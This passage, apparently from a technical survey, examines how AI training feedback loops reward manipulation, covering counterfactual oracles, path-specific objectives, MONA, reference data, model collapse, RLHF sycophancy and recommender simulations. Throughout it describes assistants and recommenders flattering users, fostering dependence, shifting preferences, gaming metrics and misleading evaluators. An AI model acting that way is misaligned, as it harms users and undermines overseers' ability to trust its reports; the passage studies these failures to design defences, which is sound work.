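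The index can still be a useful guide to ordinary product changes. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in 200 tests at Netflix, conclusions from 14 days of data agreed with those from day 63 about 95% of the time. The index is more likely to mislead when a system is trained to maximise it, because training rewards anything that raises the early measures, including things that have no effect on the outcome.

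Athey and colleagues give the example of clicks on advertisements. If the older data comes from informative advertisements, people who click are more likely to buy, so clicks predict purchases. A clickbait advertisement gets clicks without making anyone more interested in the product, and the prediction fails. They compare this to teaching to the test, and suggest adding measures such as time spent on the seller's website. A participant in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop described a similar failure. A company finds that engagement on day 7 predicts engagement on day 60, then starts sending notifications every seven days. Day-7 engagement goes up, but it no longer predicts day-60 engagement as it did before.

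A simple model shows how selection makes this worse. Suppose each candidate change has a real effect on the outcome and a spurious effect that moves only the early measures. The two effects are independent and normally distributed around zero. If their standard deviations are equal, on average half of the winning candidate's predicted gain is real. If the spurious effects have twice the standard deviation, only a fifth is. Trying more candidates raises the winner's predicted gain but leaves that fraction the same. Training can also produce tricks absent from the older data, which makes large spurious effects more likely.

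The damage from one round of optimisation may be small. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a policy trained on an index of 18-month revenue improved on the status quo, while one trained directly on revenue from the first six months showed no detectable improvement. Repeated rounds are riskier unless the company keeps checking the index against actual long-run outcomes.

Even a perfectly accurate index would not solve the problem with reply B. If B makes users dependent on the assistant, they do stay longer, and the index correctly predicts that. Asking users about regret or well-being may expose some of the harm, but users whose standards have changed may not regret anything.

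### Removing credit for influence

Changing the horizon affects both good and bad influence. Some proposals instead remove the credit a system gets for one particular kind of influence.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, consider an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. An oracle that earns rewards for accurate forecasts has a reason to give forecasts that make themselves come true. Their counterfactual oracle can earn a reward only on randomly chosen occasions when nobody sees its answer. On those occasions, called erasures, an automated system waits for the real result and scores the hidden answer against it. On all others, the oracle gets zero and shuts down before anyone reads what it wrote. Its reward is

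R = I · S(F, o)

where I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question and o is the oracle's answer. S is a proper scoring rule, which means that the best strategy is to report the true expected value. One such rule is −(F − o)². Since people's reactions to the answer can never affect a rewarded episode, the oracle does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read it.

In one experiment, a small neural network was trained to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Once the network published a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore makes 7.8 after a forecast of 6. An ordinary forecaster that always publishes the last profit it observed would forecast 7.8 next, and the profit would rise to 8.9, then 9.5, and eventually level off at 10.5. In the terms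 used earlier, the loop gain is 0.6 and the standing push is 1.8, so the deviation from 6 settles at 1.8/(1 − 0.6) = 4.5. The counterfactual oracle learns to forecast 6 and stays there, which reduces the loop gain to zero.

That answer is wrong whenever the oracle publishes it, because the company then makes 7.8. The oracle also learns only from erasures, so if they happen 1% of the time, it gets about one scored answer per 100 questions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a version in which erasures happen only inside the system's planning model. This avoids withholding real answers, but the model must correctly predict what would have happened without them.

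The method suits forecasts, since the outcome occurs whether or not anyone reads them. It works less well for advice. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a treatment will work is useful only if someone still tests the treatment after an erasure. A chat reply that nobody reads can't be scored, because it can't solve the user's problem or earn a thumbs-up.

Path-specific objectives work even when people see the output. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) ask designers to identify a "delicate" part of the world, such as a user's preferences, that is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. Training then calculates the reward for each action using the value the delicate part would have had under some default action, so the system gets credit only for its effects on everything else.

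In their illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. Under the path-specific objective, training calculates the reward as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path, because it can respond to changes in the delicate part without having a reason to cause them.

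For reply B, the objective removes the extra 0.5 if it comes from a change in the user's preferences and keeps it if it comes from something the user learned. A discount factor can't make that distinction. But the designers have to decide what to protect. If they also protect the user's trust, the objective leaves out the disappointment that follows reply C, and C scores highest, at 1.2.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt faced this choice in a simulated recommender with an outer loop that regularly replaced the worst models with copies of the best. They protected users' preferences but not their loyalty, and applied the objective to the score that decided which models to copy. Preferences drifted more slowly than under ordinary selection, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Preferences still drifted because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations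 changed their tastes somewhat. The objective removes only the incentive to change people, so it is safe only if accidental changes are unlikely to do harm.

It also depends on a quantity that experiments usually can't measure. Nobody can observe a reader who has used a recommender for a month but whose tastes developed as they would have without it. Developers must simulate that reader or make a simplifying assumption, such as that preferences stay as they were at the start.

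Judging outcomes by a person's initial preferences can also backfire. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Derek, who wants to be a poet but would be miserable as one. A system that maximises reward according to his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there. They compare eight objectives for people whose preferences can change, including myopic and initial-preference versions. Each objective either rewards undesirable influence in some cases or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy.

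### A short horizon with a far-sighted evaluator

One proposed compromise moves the long-term judgement from the learner to its evaluator. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call it MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. The learner maximises only the reward for its current step, but that reward includes an evaluator's estimate of how the action will affect the future:

reward = immediate reward + approval

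The evaluator can be a person or a model. With an evaluator who understands each reply and gives no credit for making the user easier to please, the earlier example becomes:

| Reply | Rating now | Approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| B, if it teaches the user something | 0.8 | +0.5 | 1.3 |
| B, if it makes the user easier to please | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| C | 1.2 | −0.5 | 0.7 |

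The learner now picks the useful version of B over A, and A over both the manipulative version of B and the flattery. It has no incentive to raise its ratings in later steps, because those ratings don't count towards the current reward. It also can't learn a good long-term strategy that the evaluator fails to recognise.

The learner still has an incentive to mislead the evaluator within a single step. MONA therefore doesn't solve sycophancy in individual replies, because flattery will score well if the evaluator also likes it. Hiding part of the output from the evaluator makes the output harder to evaluate. *Open Problems with Myopia* discusses an AI system that plans to write a novel full of pro-AI propaganda. An evaluator who reads the novel may find it persuasive and approve, but without reading it they can't easily predict its effect on readers.

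The approval must also be a prediction made without using what happened after the action. If it depends on observed outcomes, the learner can again gain by influencing later steps. A company therefore can't use a user's six-month outcome as the approval for the replies that user received. It could train the evaluator on long-term studies of other systems, or use a surrogate index fitted to older data, although the learner might then find replies that exploit the index's errors. If the company keeps retraining the evaluator on results from its own assistant, the assistant can again influence its own approval, this time through the outer loop. For example, an evaluator that learns from satisfied but dependent users will start to approve of reply B.

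## What theory says about mixing in fixed reference data

Reference data can keep an assistant and its evaluator from drifting together, because the assistant has had no influence on that data.

Suppose an assistant praises users' drafts in 10 percentage points more replies than independent raters would want, and each round of training on user feedback multiplies this excess by g = 1.25. The company then makes a fraction a of each round's data fixed, unbiased ratings. In a simple linear illustration, where the trained assistant ends up at the average of its data, only the other 1 − a carries the excess forward:

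e(t+1) = (1 − a)·g·e(t)

The excess shrinks if a is greater than 1 − 1/g, which is 20% here.

| Fixed share a | Loop gain | Excess after five rounds (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.25 | 30.5 |
| 10% | 1.125 | 18.0 |
| 20% | 1.00 | 10.0 |
| 30% | 0.875 | 5.1 |
| 50% | 0.625 | 1.0 |

Random displays reduce the gain by the same formula, but they make the product worse for users, whereas reference data only has to be collected. However, reference data slows learning. If users' needs change by 10 points for reasons unrelated to the assistant, a system trained on a mix with 30% fixed data adjusts by only 7 points.

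### Reference data has to cover the biased situations

The illustration assumes that the fixed data covers the situations where feedback is biased. Suppose users reward flattery only when they ask about their own writing, and the reference data consists of maths and chemistry questions. Even if half of all the training data is fixed, the gain on questions about users' writing stays at 1.25, because none of the fixed data covers them. If 2% of the examples about users' writing come from the reference set, the gain there is 1.225.

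A neural network applies some of what it learns on one kind of prompt to other kinds, so the true gain may be lower, but this isn't guaranteed. In one experiment, a chat model learned to manipulate users even when fixed safety data was as much as 75% of the training mix.

### When retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when repeated retraining converges although the model's predictions affect the data. For example, a bank that predicts a default may charge the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. Their condition depends on three quantities:

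- s is the most the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit.
- L is the fastest that the slope of the training loss can change as the parameters or the data change.
- c is the least curvature of the loss, which has to be above zero (strong convexity).

If two versions of a model start a distance D apart, one round of retraining leaves them at most (sL/c)·D apart. The ratio sL/c is therefore an upper limit on the loop gain. If the ratio is below 1, retraining converges to the same stable point wherever it starts.

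The theorem also covers data that includes a fixed reference set. If a fraction a of the data is fixed, the whole mixture shifts only 1 − a times as far, and the limit falls to (1 − a)·sL/c. So the rule from the linear illustration also gives a guarantee for any model that meets the theorem's assumptions.

Those assumptions are demanding, and Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of them is missing. Suppose an outcome jumps from 1 to 0 once the forecast reaches 1/2. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1 forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) also warns that such jumps can quickly destabilise a system. A top-ten list has them, because a tiny change in score can move an article from eleventh place onto the list.

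A neural network's loss is also not strongly convex in its parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves convergence under a weaker condition, strong convexity in the model's predictions, which squared error satisfies. The proof still requires that small changes in the predictions have only small effects on the data.

Retraining can settle on a stable model that isn't a good one. Suppose an event has a 70% chance if nobody forecasts it, and each point by which a published forecast exceeds 50% adds 0.2 points to that chance. Retraining settles at a forecast of 75%, because publishing that forecast makes the true chance 75%. A forecast of 83% would have a lower average squared error, because it makes the event more likely and so easier to predict. If half the training data comes from events that nobody forecast, retraining settles at 72%. That is closer to the 70%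 chance without a forecast, but publishing a 72% forecast raises the true chance to about 74%.

### Models that label their own training data

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied datasets that grow by m examples with human labels and k with the current model's labels in each round. If one round of training adds at most δ to the bias in the data, the model's bias never differs from that of the human labels by more than

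δ·(m + k)/m

If a = m/(m + k) is the share of labels that come from humans and δ is the one-round error, the limit is δ/a. The error can reach twice the one-round error when half the labels are human, and five times when a fifth are. The human labels are new in each round, but they come from people the model hasn't influenced. They also cover the same distribution of inputs as the model's labels, so the proof assumes the coverage condition.

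The limit is useful only if δ is small. In one experiment, a model labelled the people in photographs of activities such as cooking. For the activities the researchers tracked, 70% of the labels in the original data were female, but 90% of the first model's predictions were. With a δ of 20 points and half human labels, the limit is 110%, which no share of predictions could reach. After 16 rounds, the share had risen to 95%. In an image-classification task with a much smaller δ and the same mix, the share of predictions for an over-represented class rose by only 0.3 points over 90 rounds.

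How a model chooses its labels strongly affects δ. Suppose two-thirds of a set of indistinguishable photographs show nurses and the rest show doctors. A model that always picks the likelier label calls everyone a nurse, while one that samples from its probabilities keeps the two-thirds share. Taori and Hashimoto found a similar difference with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. When the model searched for the most likely text, the average number of quotation marks per output, a sign of repetition, rose from 2.5 to 5.7 in 13 rounds and exceeded the predicted limit. When it sampled, the average rose from 0.4 to 0.6. In both runs, one-fifth of the text was written by humans.

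### Replacing old data or accumulating it

A fixed set of original data can become a very small share of the total as a system's own outputs accumulate. Researchers studying "model collapse", the degradation of models trained on earlier models' outputs, disagree about how much this matters.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared two ways of handling old data in linear regression. Each model generates new data with some random noise, and the next model trains either on that data alone or on everything so far. The table gives the test error as a multiple of the first model's:

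| Model number | Replace old data | Accumulate data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |

If the data accumulates, the data from round i makes up 1/i of the total when it arrives, so its noise adds only 1/i² to the squared error. These additions never sum to more than π²/6, or about 1.64. The error of small language models trained on children's stories also rose when each generation's text replaced the last, and stayed level or fell when the text accumulated.

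However, the errors in this proof are random, and the models' outputs enter the data unfiltered. Gerstgrasser and colleagues leave human selection to future work. Selection can push in the same direction every round, in which case accumulating data only slows the drift. In a linear illustration with a gain of 1 and a push of 2 points per round, the tenth model is off by 18 points if new data replaces old, and by 3.9 points if data accumulates. With accumulation, the deviation reaches 8.4 points by the hundredth model and keeps growing at a slowing rate. Keeping half of every round's data fixed holds the deviation at 2 points.

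Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, proved that keeping a constant share of the original data in the training set can keep retraining stable without fresh data. Their proof requires a good first model and, even in the best case, a training set that is less than one-third generated data. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, extended the result to any share of generated data, provided the model can fit the real data closely enough. In the ideal case, the loop gain in their analysis equals the generated share, which is the linear rule with g = 1.

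Later results differ partly because they define collapse differently. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) found that as little as 1% synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving a regression model. *Model non-collapse* (2025) found no such effect when estimating category frequencies, as long as the share of real data stays above some positive constant. Both papers study how much a model improves with more data. That improvement can stall even when no deviation grows from round to round. *Position* (2025), a review of the competing definitions, concludes that runaway error is unlikely when real and synthetic data accumulate together, but that models are likely to lose some rare kinds of real data.

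### When people choose the outputs

Image generators such as Midjourney offer four pictures for each prompt, and users pick the one they like. Ferbach and colleagues modelled what happens when the next version trains on those picks. In their model, a user picks one of K candidates, each with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the candidate's appeal. Without reference data, the generator converges on producing only the most appealing outputs.

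Choosing one of K candidates can multiply an output's share by at most K in a round, so K acts as a worst-case loop gain. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) proved in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* that retraining converges to a single distribution if the reference share exceeds 1 − 1/K. This is the linear threshold with g = K, which is 50% for two candidates and 75% for four. With four candidates and 80% reference data, no output can become more than four times as common as it is in the reference data.

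Weaker preferences need less. Suppose users see two replies at a time and prefer a flattering one to a frank one 60% of the time. While flattery is rare, nearly every flattering reply competes with a frank one, so its share grows by a factor of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 per round. The linear threshold is then 17%. If 5% of the replies in the reference data are flattering, the model's share eventually settles as follows:

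| Reference share | Flattering replies |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 15% |
| 30% | 9% |
| 50% | 6% |

Even a share of reference data below the threshold stops flattery from taking over completely, but flattery still reaches a level far above that in the reference data. Above the threshold, each further increase in the share reduces flattery by less.

Reference data also makes the outcome less sensitive to small differences in appeal. Zhao and colleagues found that without it, retraining still converges, but a slight change in the rewards can lead to a very different result, because an output with a tiny advantage eventually displaces all others. Reference data is less effective against deliberate manipulation. In image experiments, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data failed to protect a model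 from users who chose outputs to mislead it.

*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, selecting synthetic data with several different reward functions can preserve variety without any real data. This would not remove a bias common to all the reward functions, such as a preference for flattery that every group of users shares.

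### When users' tastes change as well

All these models of selection assume that users' preferences stay fixed. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let preferences drift towards whatever the generative model produces. Without reference data, an output that starts with a large enough advantage takes over both the model's outputs and users' preferences. With enough reference data, the model and the preferences converge to the same combination wherever they start.

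The theorem sets an extremely conservative threshold for "enough" reference data. At the preference strength Wei and colleagues used in their main experiments, it would allow less than one generated example in ten billion. Yet an image model trained with 10% generated data stayed close to an even mix of ten classes for 20 rounds, whether the simulated users initially preferred aeroplanes or cats. With only generated data, aeroplanes rose from about 10% of the images to over 95% when users initially preferred them.

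In the experiment, users' preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's outputs in each round, so after 20 rounds they still kept about 82% of their starting values. The runs show that reference data can keep a model stable when preferences are nearly fixed, but they were too short to show users' preferences converging.

Wei and colleagues also tested the choice of reference data. They wanted four classes (frogs, horses, ships and trucks) each to keep at least 8% of the output when users initially preferred aeroplanes. When evenly spread reference data made up half of each batch, all four classes fell short, at 5.9% to 7.7%. A reference set designed to protect those classes kept them at 8.4% to 11.3% while making up only a third of each batch. For a chat assistant, the equivalent would be to concentrate the reference data on situations where users reward flattery, so the developer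 would need to know what those situations are.

### Two anchors in RLHF

Developers who use RLHF can anchor the model in two ways. With both anchors, training maximises

E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) + c·E[log π(z)]

r(x,y) is the reward model's score for reply y to prompt x, π is the model being trained, and π_ref is a reference model, usually the version from before RLHF. The last term keeps training the model to predict passages z from its original training text. OpenAI used both anchors in InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022.

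The KL divergence is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over the replies that the new model writes. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it becomes large if the new model often writes replies that the reference model would almost never write. Without the text term, the best policy has a simple form:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·e^(r(x,y)/β)

If the reference model flatters in 5% of its replies and the reward model scores flattery 1 point higher than frankness, training with a penalty weight of β = 1 multiplies the odds of flattery by e, or about 2.7, and raises its share to 12.5%. With β = 0.2, the share rises to 89%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives the general result that stronger optimisation makes a trait more common if it is over-represented among the reference model's high-scoring replies. The penalty limits the effect of a biased reward model but doesn't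 remove it, and it also preserves any flattery the reference model already had.

The text term is literally reference data, since its passages stay the same whatever the assistant does. It helps preserve the model's general command of language and facts. But few of the passages show an assistant responding to a user's draft. A model could predict encyclopaedia articles as well as ever and still flatter everyone who asks for feedback, so the term often fails the coverage condition.

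The KL penalty works as an anchor only while the reference model stays the same. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, note that developers can instead measure it against the model from the previous round. In the example with β = 1, the share of flattering replies then develops very differently:

| Round | Fixed reference | Reference refreshed every round |
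|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 28% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 51% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 89% |
| 10 | 12.5% | 99.9% |

Each refresh makes the latest level of flattery the new starting point, so the odds multiply by e again. After t rounds, the result is the same as one round with a penalty of β/t. Ferbach and colleagues found the same relationship for retraining on outputs that users choose from a very large number of candidates, where t rounds are equivalent to RLHF with β = 1/t. A refreshed reference limits how far the model can move in each round, but not how far it can move in total.

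The difference is larger if flattery also changes the next reward model. Let u be the increase in the log-odds of flattery since the start, and suppose each unit of u adds k points to flattery's reward advantage. The loop gain is k/β with a fixed reference, so a strong enough penalty brings it below 1. With a refreshed reference, the gain is 1 + k/β, which stays above 1 however strong the penalty is.

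Neither anchor directly constrains the reward model. Gauthier and colleagues analyse what happens when developers keep retraining the reward model on the assistant's latest replies. The assistant finds replies that the reward model overrates, and training on those replies can reinforce the same errors. Their analysis applies to both fixed and refreshed references. They propose an extra penalty based on how the assistant's replies would change the next reward model, and it prevented the problem in tests with a small language model. This is the opposite of the reasoning behind myopic objectives, because the problem here comes from ignoring the influence on later training.

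Retraining the reward model can also help. In the simulations in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), the assistant exploited the reward model's errors less as the rounds went on, although the improvement levelled off after about three rounds. Restarting each round from the original base model was the most robust option, but it reduced flexibility. The new labels in these simulations came from a fixed "gold-standard" reward model, so every round added information from outside the loop. Ratings from users whose standards have shifted would not add that outside information.

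A developer can bring in such information by mixing a fixed set of independent human judgements into each round of reward-model training. If those judgements cover the situations in which users reward flattery, they reduce the gain through the reward model by roughly the factor 1 − a. The developer also has to preserve their weight when adding new signals. OpenAI believes that the changes in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, including the new thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, weakened the primary reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

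## What simulations and randomised logs show for recommenders

In a simulation, researchers can run a recommender for many rounds, then run it again without the feedback and compare the results. They also know exactly what each simulated user wants, whereas no company can observe what its real users want.

### Retraining and similarity between users

Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users with fixed preferences. Ten new items appeared at each step, and each user chose one item based on their preferences and the item's place in the list. Four ordinary recommenders each ranked items by a different measure: popularity, match with the user's interests (content filtering), the choices of the user's friends (social filtering), and hidden traits of users and items inferred from past choices (matrix factorisation). For comparison, the study also included a random ranking and an ideal one based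 on users' true preferences.

In one version of their simulation, Chaney and colleagues trained each recommender once, after 50 steps. Users' choices became slightly more alike than under ideal recommendations, but the difference soon disappeared. In the other, they retrained the recommenders at every step after the tenth. All except the random one made users more alike than under ideal recommendations, and the gap kept widening without a matching gain in the value users got from their choices.

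Similarity was the number of items both users had chosen, divided by the number either had chosen. If two users have each chosen 50 items and share ten of them, their similarity is 10/90, or 0.11. If they share 20, it is 20/80, or 0.25.

Users who got less value from their choices had generally become more like their nearest neighbour. Matrix factorisation and content filtering made users alike to a similar degree, but matrix factorisation concentrated their choices on fewer items. A company that tracks only the similarity between users could therefore miss growing inequality in how often items are chosen.

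Chaney and colleagues also briefly tried reweighting the data. With repeated retraining, reweighting could both increase the value to users and make users less similar to each other, as the theory predicts for a feedback loop that runs only through the log.

The simulation may exaggerate the harm because its users already knew, on average, 98% of an item's value before choosing it. The recommenders had little useful information to add, but their rankings could still lead users away from better choices.

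### Adjusting for the recommender's own predictions

Krauth and colleagues tested whether feedback is what makes users alike. They trained the same model separately on ratings of its own recommendations and on ratings of items picked at random. The difference between the results is the effect of feedback.

They did this in a version of Chaney and colleagues' simulation and in another based on real film ratings. Feedback made users' recommendations more alike in the film simulation, but in the Chaney simulation it made them less alike than training on random ratings did.

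This doesn't contradict Chaney and colleagues, who compared their recommenders with an ideal one. A recommender can fall short of the ideal because it has little data or describes users too crudely, even if it hasn't influenced its data. Krauth and colleagues suggest that such factors sometimes affect similarity more than feedback does.

The correction method CAFL relies on the observation that past ratings can affect today's recommendations only through the model's current estimates of what users like. The company has those estimates and knows the rule that turns them into recommendations, so it can calculate each item's propensity for each user and apply inverse-propensity weighting when it trains the next model.

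Plain weighting fails if a site never recommends the same item to the same user twice, because the propensity drops to zero after the first time. CAFL fills the gap with ratings from rounds in which the site could have shown that item to that user. The proof needs three assumptions:

- Recommending an item to one user doesn't affect the ratings of other users or other items in the same round.
- A user's reaction to an item stays the same from round to round.
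- Every item has some chance of reaching every user in at least one round.

Suppose a site has 100 possible pairings of a reader with an article, makes one recommendation per step and never repeats a pairing. If the site recommends at random, CAFL gives all the ratings equal weight after 50 steps. Now suppose the site favours one pairing and gives it a 10% chance of being recommended. CAFL gives its rating 55% of that weight if the site showed the pairing at step 1, and 20% if it showed it at step 50. The early rating gets more weight because the site couldn't show that pairing again in the next 49 steps.

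CAFL doesn't require a company to set aside traffic for random recommendations, but the third assumption means that its ordinary recommendations must be partly random. They were very random in the main comparison with earlier methods, where each of a user's top 100 items, out of 1,000, was only ten times as likely to appear as any other item. About 47% of recommendations therefore came from outside the top 100. CAFL's mean squared error was 1.82, against 2.00 without correction and 1.90 for the best earlier method. A front page that shows only its highest-ranked articles would provide much less of the randomness CAFL needs.

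In the other two simulations, CAFL predicted more accurately than uncorrected training, though training on random ratings was usually better still. Like random ratings, CAFL reduced similarity between users in the film simulation and increased it in the version of Chaney and colleagues' simulation. A company that wants variety therefore can't rely on removing feedback.

The second assumption rules out changes in taste. Krauth and colleagues note that CAFL can use a model in which preferences vary over time, but the developers would have to choose a suitable one.

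### How selection undid short-sighted training

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied systems that can improve their scores by changing their users. They define auto-induced distributional shift as a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. This includes changes in who uses a site and in what users want, and either can make clicks easier to predict.

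An incentive to influence later inputs may exist without affecting what a system learns. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "revealed" if the learning algorithm, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the rewarded behaviour more often than chance, and "hidden" otherwise. Myopic training is meant to keep the incentive to influence later inputs hidden.

They built two small tests to check whether it does. In one, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its current and previous choices:

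| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current step's reward by 1/2 but lowers the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always defects gets −1/2 per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0. A learner with a discount factor above 1/2 should therefore cooperate, and a myopic one should defect. Despite its name, cooperating represents giving up reward now to improve later inputs, the behaviour that myopic training is supposed to prevent.

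In the other test, the system predicts two random numbers that both average zero. If it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable in the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current squared error, so it reduces total error over the two steps if the other number's variance is larger than about 0.25. A myopic learner should predict zero for both.

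Ordinary myopic training passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each learner was still myopic, but many now cooperated. Cooperation was more common with larger populations and shorter intervals between selections.

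The selection step compared learners only on their reward in the last step of each interval, not on their total reward over time. By that last step, a learner that had been cooperating was getting 0 and one that had been defecting was getting −1/2, so the cooperator looked better.

Cooperation can persist even when selection happens after every step. In Krueger and colleagues' example, five agents are cooperating when one switches to defecting. It earns 1/2, so selection replaces another agent with a copy of it. Once both have defected for a while, they earn −1/2 each while the others still earn 0, so selection replaces the defectors with cooperators.

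A company that chooses between recommenders using a one-day test can still reward them for influencing readers if each has already served its own group of readers for a month.

Some myopic learners failed even without selection. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning, which keeps a running average of the reward for each choice and usually picks the choice with the higher average. It mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs. Repeated defection earns 1/2 the first time and −1/2 each time after that, which can pull the average for defecting down to the average for cooperating. The failure happened only with a particular starting history, so these runs show that it is possible but give little evidence of how common it is.

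### Rotating learners between groups of users

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. It runs as many copies of the environment as there are learners and moves every learner to a different copy after each step. For a company, this would mean rotating candidate recommenders between groups of users.

When a learner cooperates, it improves the next step for whichever learner takes its place. In any given situation, a defector still earns 1/2 more than a cooperator, so selection now favours defecting. The number of learners must exceed the number of steps between selections, or a learner could return to a copy it had already influenced.

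Context swapping brought behaviour in both tests close to that of ordinary myopic training and eliminated the failures in Q-learning. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection after every step, where cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time.

The technique did not work in a simulated news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which a small neural network learned to predict which article a user would click. Users became more or less loyal to the site depending on their interest in the top article, and their interest in its topic always increased.

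With population-based training, the network became accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The mix of users changed faster too, and usually consisted of a single type after a few hundred steps. Learners with an accuracy above 60% caused more change than ordinary training did, while less accurate ones caused less, presumably because they couldn't predict users well enough to benefit from changing them.

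Adding context swapping made no significant difference to how fast or how far users changed. Without population-based training, it mainly hampered learning. Krueger and colleagues suspect that the copies became too different. If one group of users comes to prefer sport and another politics, a recommender that has learned from the first will do badly with the second.

The remedy therefore worked when every copy required the same behaviour, but failed when the groups drifted apart. Real groups of readers would probably also drift apart if different recommenders shaped their interests. Path-specific objectives may work better here, because they slowed the drift in a similar simulation without moving learners between groups.

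### Penalising changes in preferences

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to predict, before deployment, how a recommender would change its users' preferences. They trained a neural network on logged choices to predict what each user would choose next, which required it to estimate how the user's preferences had developed. They could then let a new recommender interact with the network and observe how the simulated preferences changed.

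They scored each choice by the user's preferences at the time, the user's initial preferences, and the preferences the user would have developed under random recommendations, a rough stand-in for how people change without a recommender. An ordinary recommender maximises only the first score. The penalised version maximises the sum of all three, so it gains less from a choice that users like only because the recommender has changed their preferences.

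The test used simulated users whose choices were more predictable if they had certain preferences. A recommender could therefore get more engagement by moving users towards those preferences. The table gives total scores for recommenders trained directly on the simulated users:

| Scored by | Myopic | Long horizon | Myopic, penalised | Long horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
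| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by changing users so much that their original selves would have placed no value on what they later chose. The myopic one pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly. The penalty protected users' initial preferences better than myopia did, and it worked best with a long horizon, because a recommender needs to plan ahead to avoid gradual changes in preferences.

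The penalty also reduced engagement. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, but the penalised long-horizon recommender scored 30% lower on current preferences than the unpenalised one, a difference that would matter to a company whose revenue depends on engagement.

In practice, a company would have to train and evaluate the recommender on the learned model of its users, and Carroll and colleagues tested this too. The penalised recommender trained this way scored 15.5 with the true simulated users, almost as high as after direct training. The learned model overestimated the unpenalised recommender's score, at 7.2 instead of the true 3.4. It still ranked the two correctly, so it could be useful for comparing recommenders even if it understates the harm.

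Carroll and colleagues chose a setting that rewards manipulation, so their results can't show how often real recommenders manipulate people. Their method must also assume a rule for how people choose between items, given their preferences. They still got reasonable predictions when they tried a partly wrong rule, but real users may differ from the assumed rule in ways they didn't test.

All these simulations depend on their model of the user. In Chaney and colleagues' model, preferences never change. In Krueger and colleagues' news site, interest in a topic rises whenever the site shows it, so some drift is certain. Each simulation can show what follows from its assumptions, but not whether they hold. *T-RECS* (Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 15 simulation studies of recommenders and related systems. Researchers had written separate software for 12 of them, and studies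 of "filter bubbles" each used their own definition and measure. When two studies' results differ, it is therefore hard to tell whether the difference reflects the world or only their set-up.

### Measuring feedback with small random changes

Logs record real people's reactions, but researchers can't use an ordinary log to separate a system's influence from everything else that makes today's predictions resemble yesterday's.

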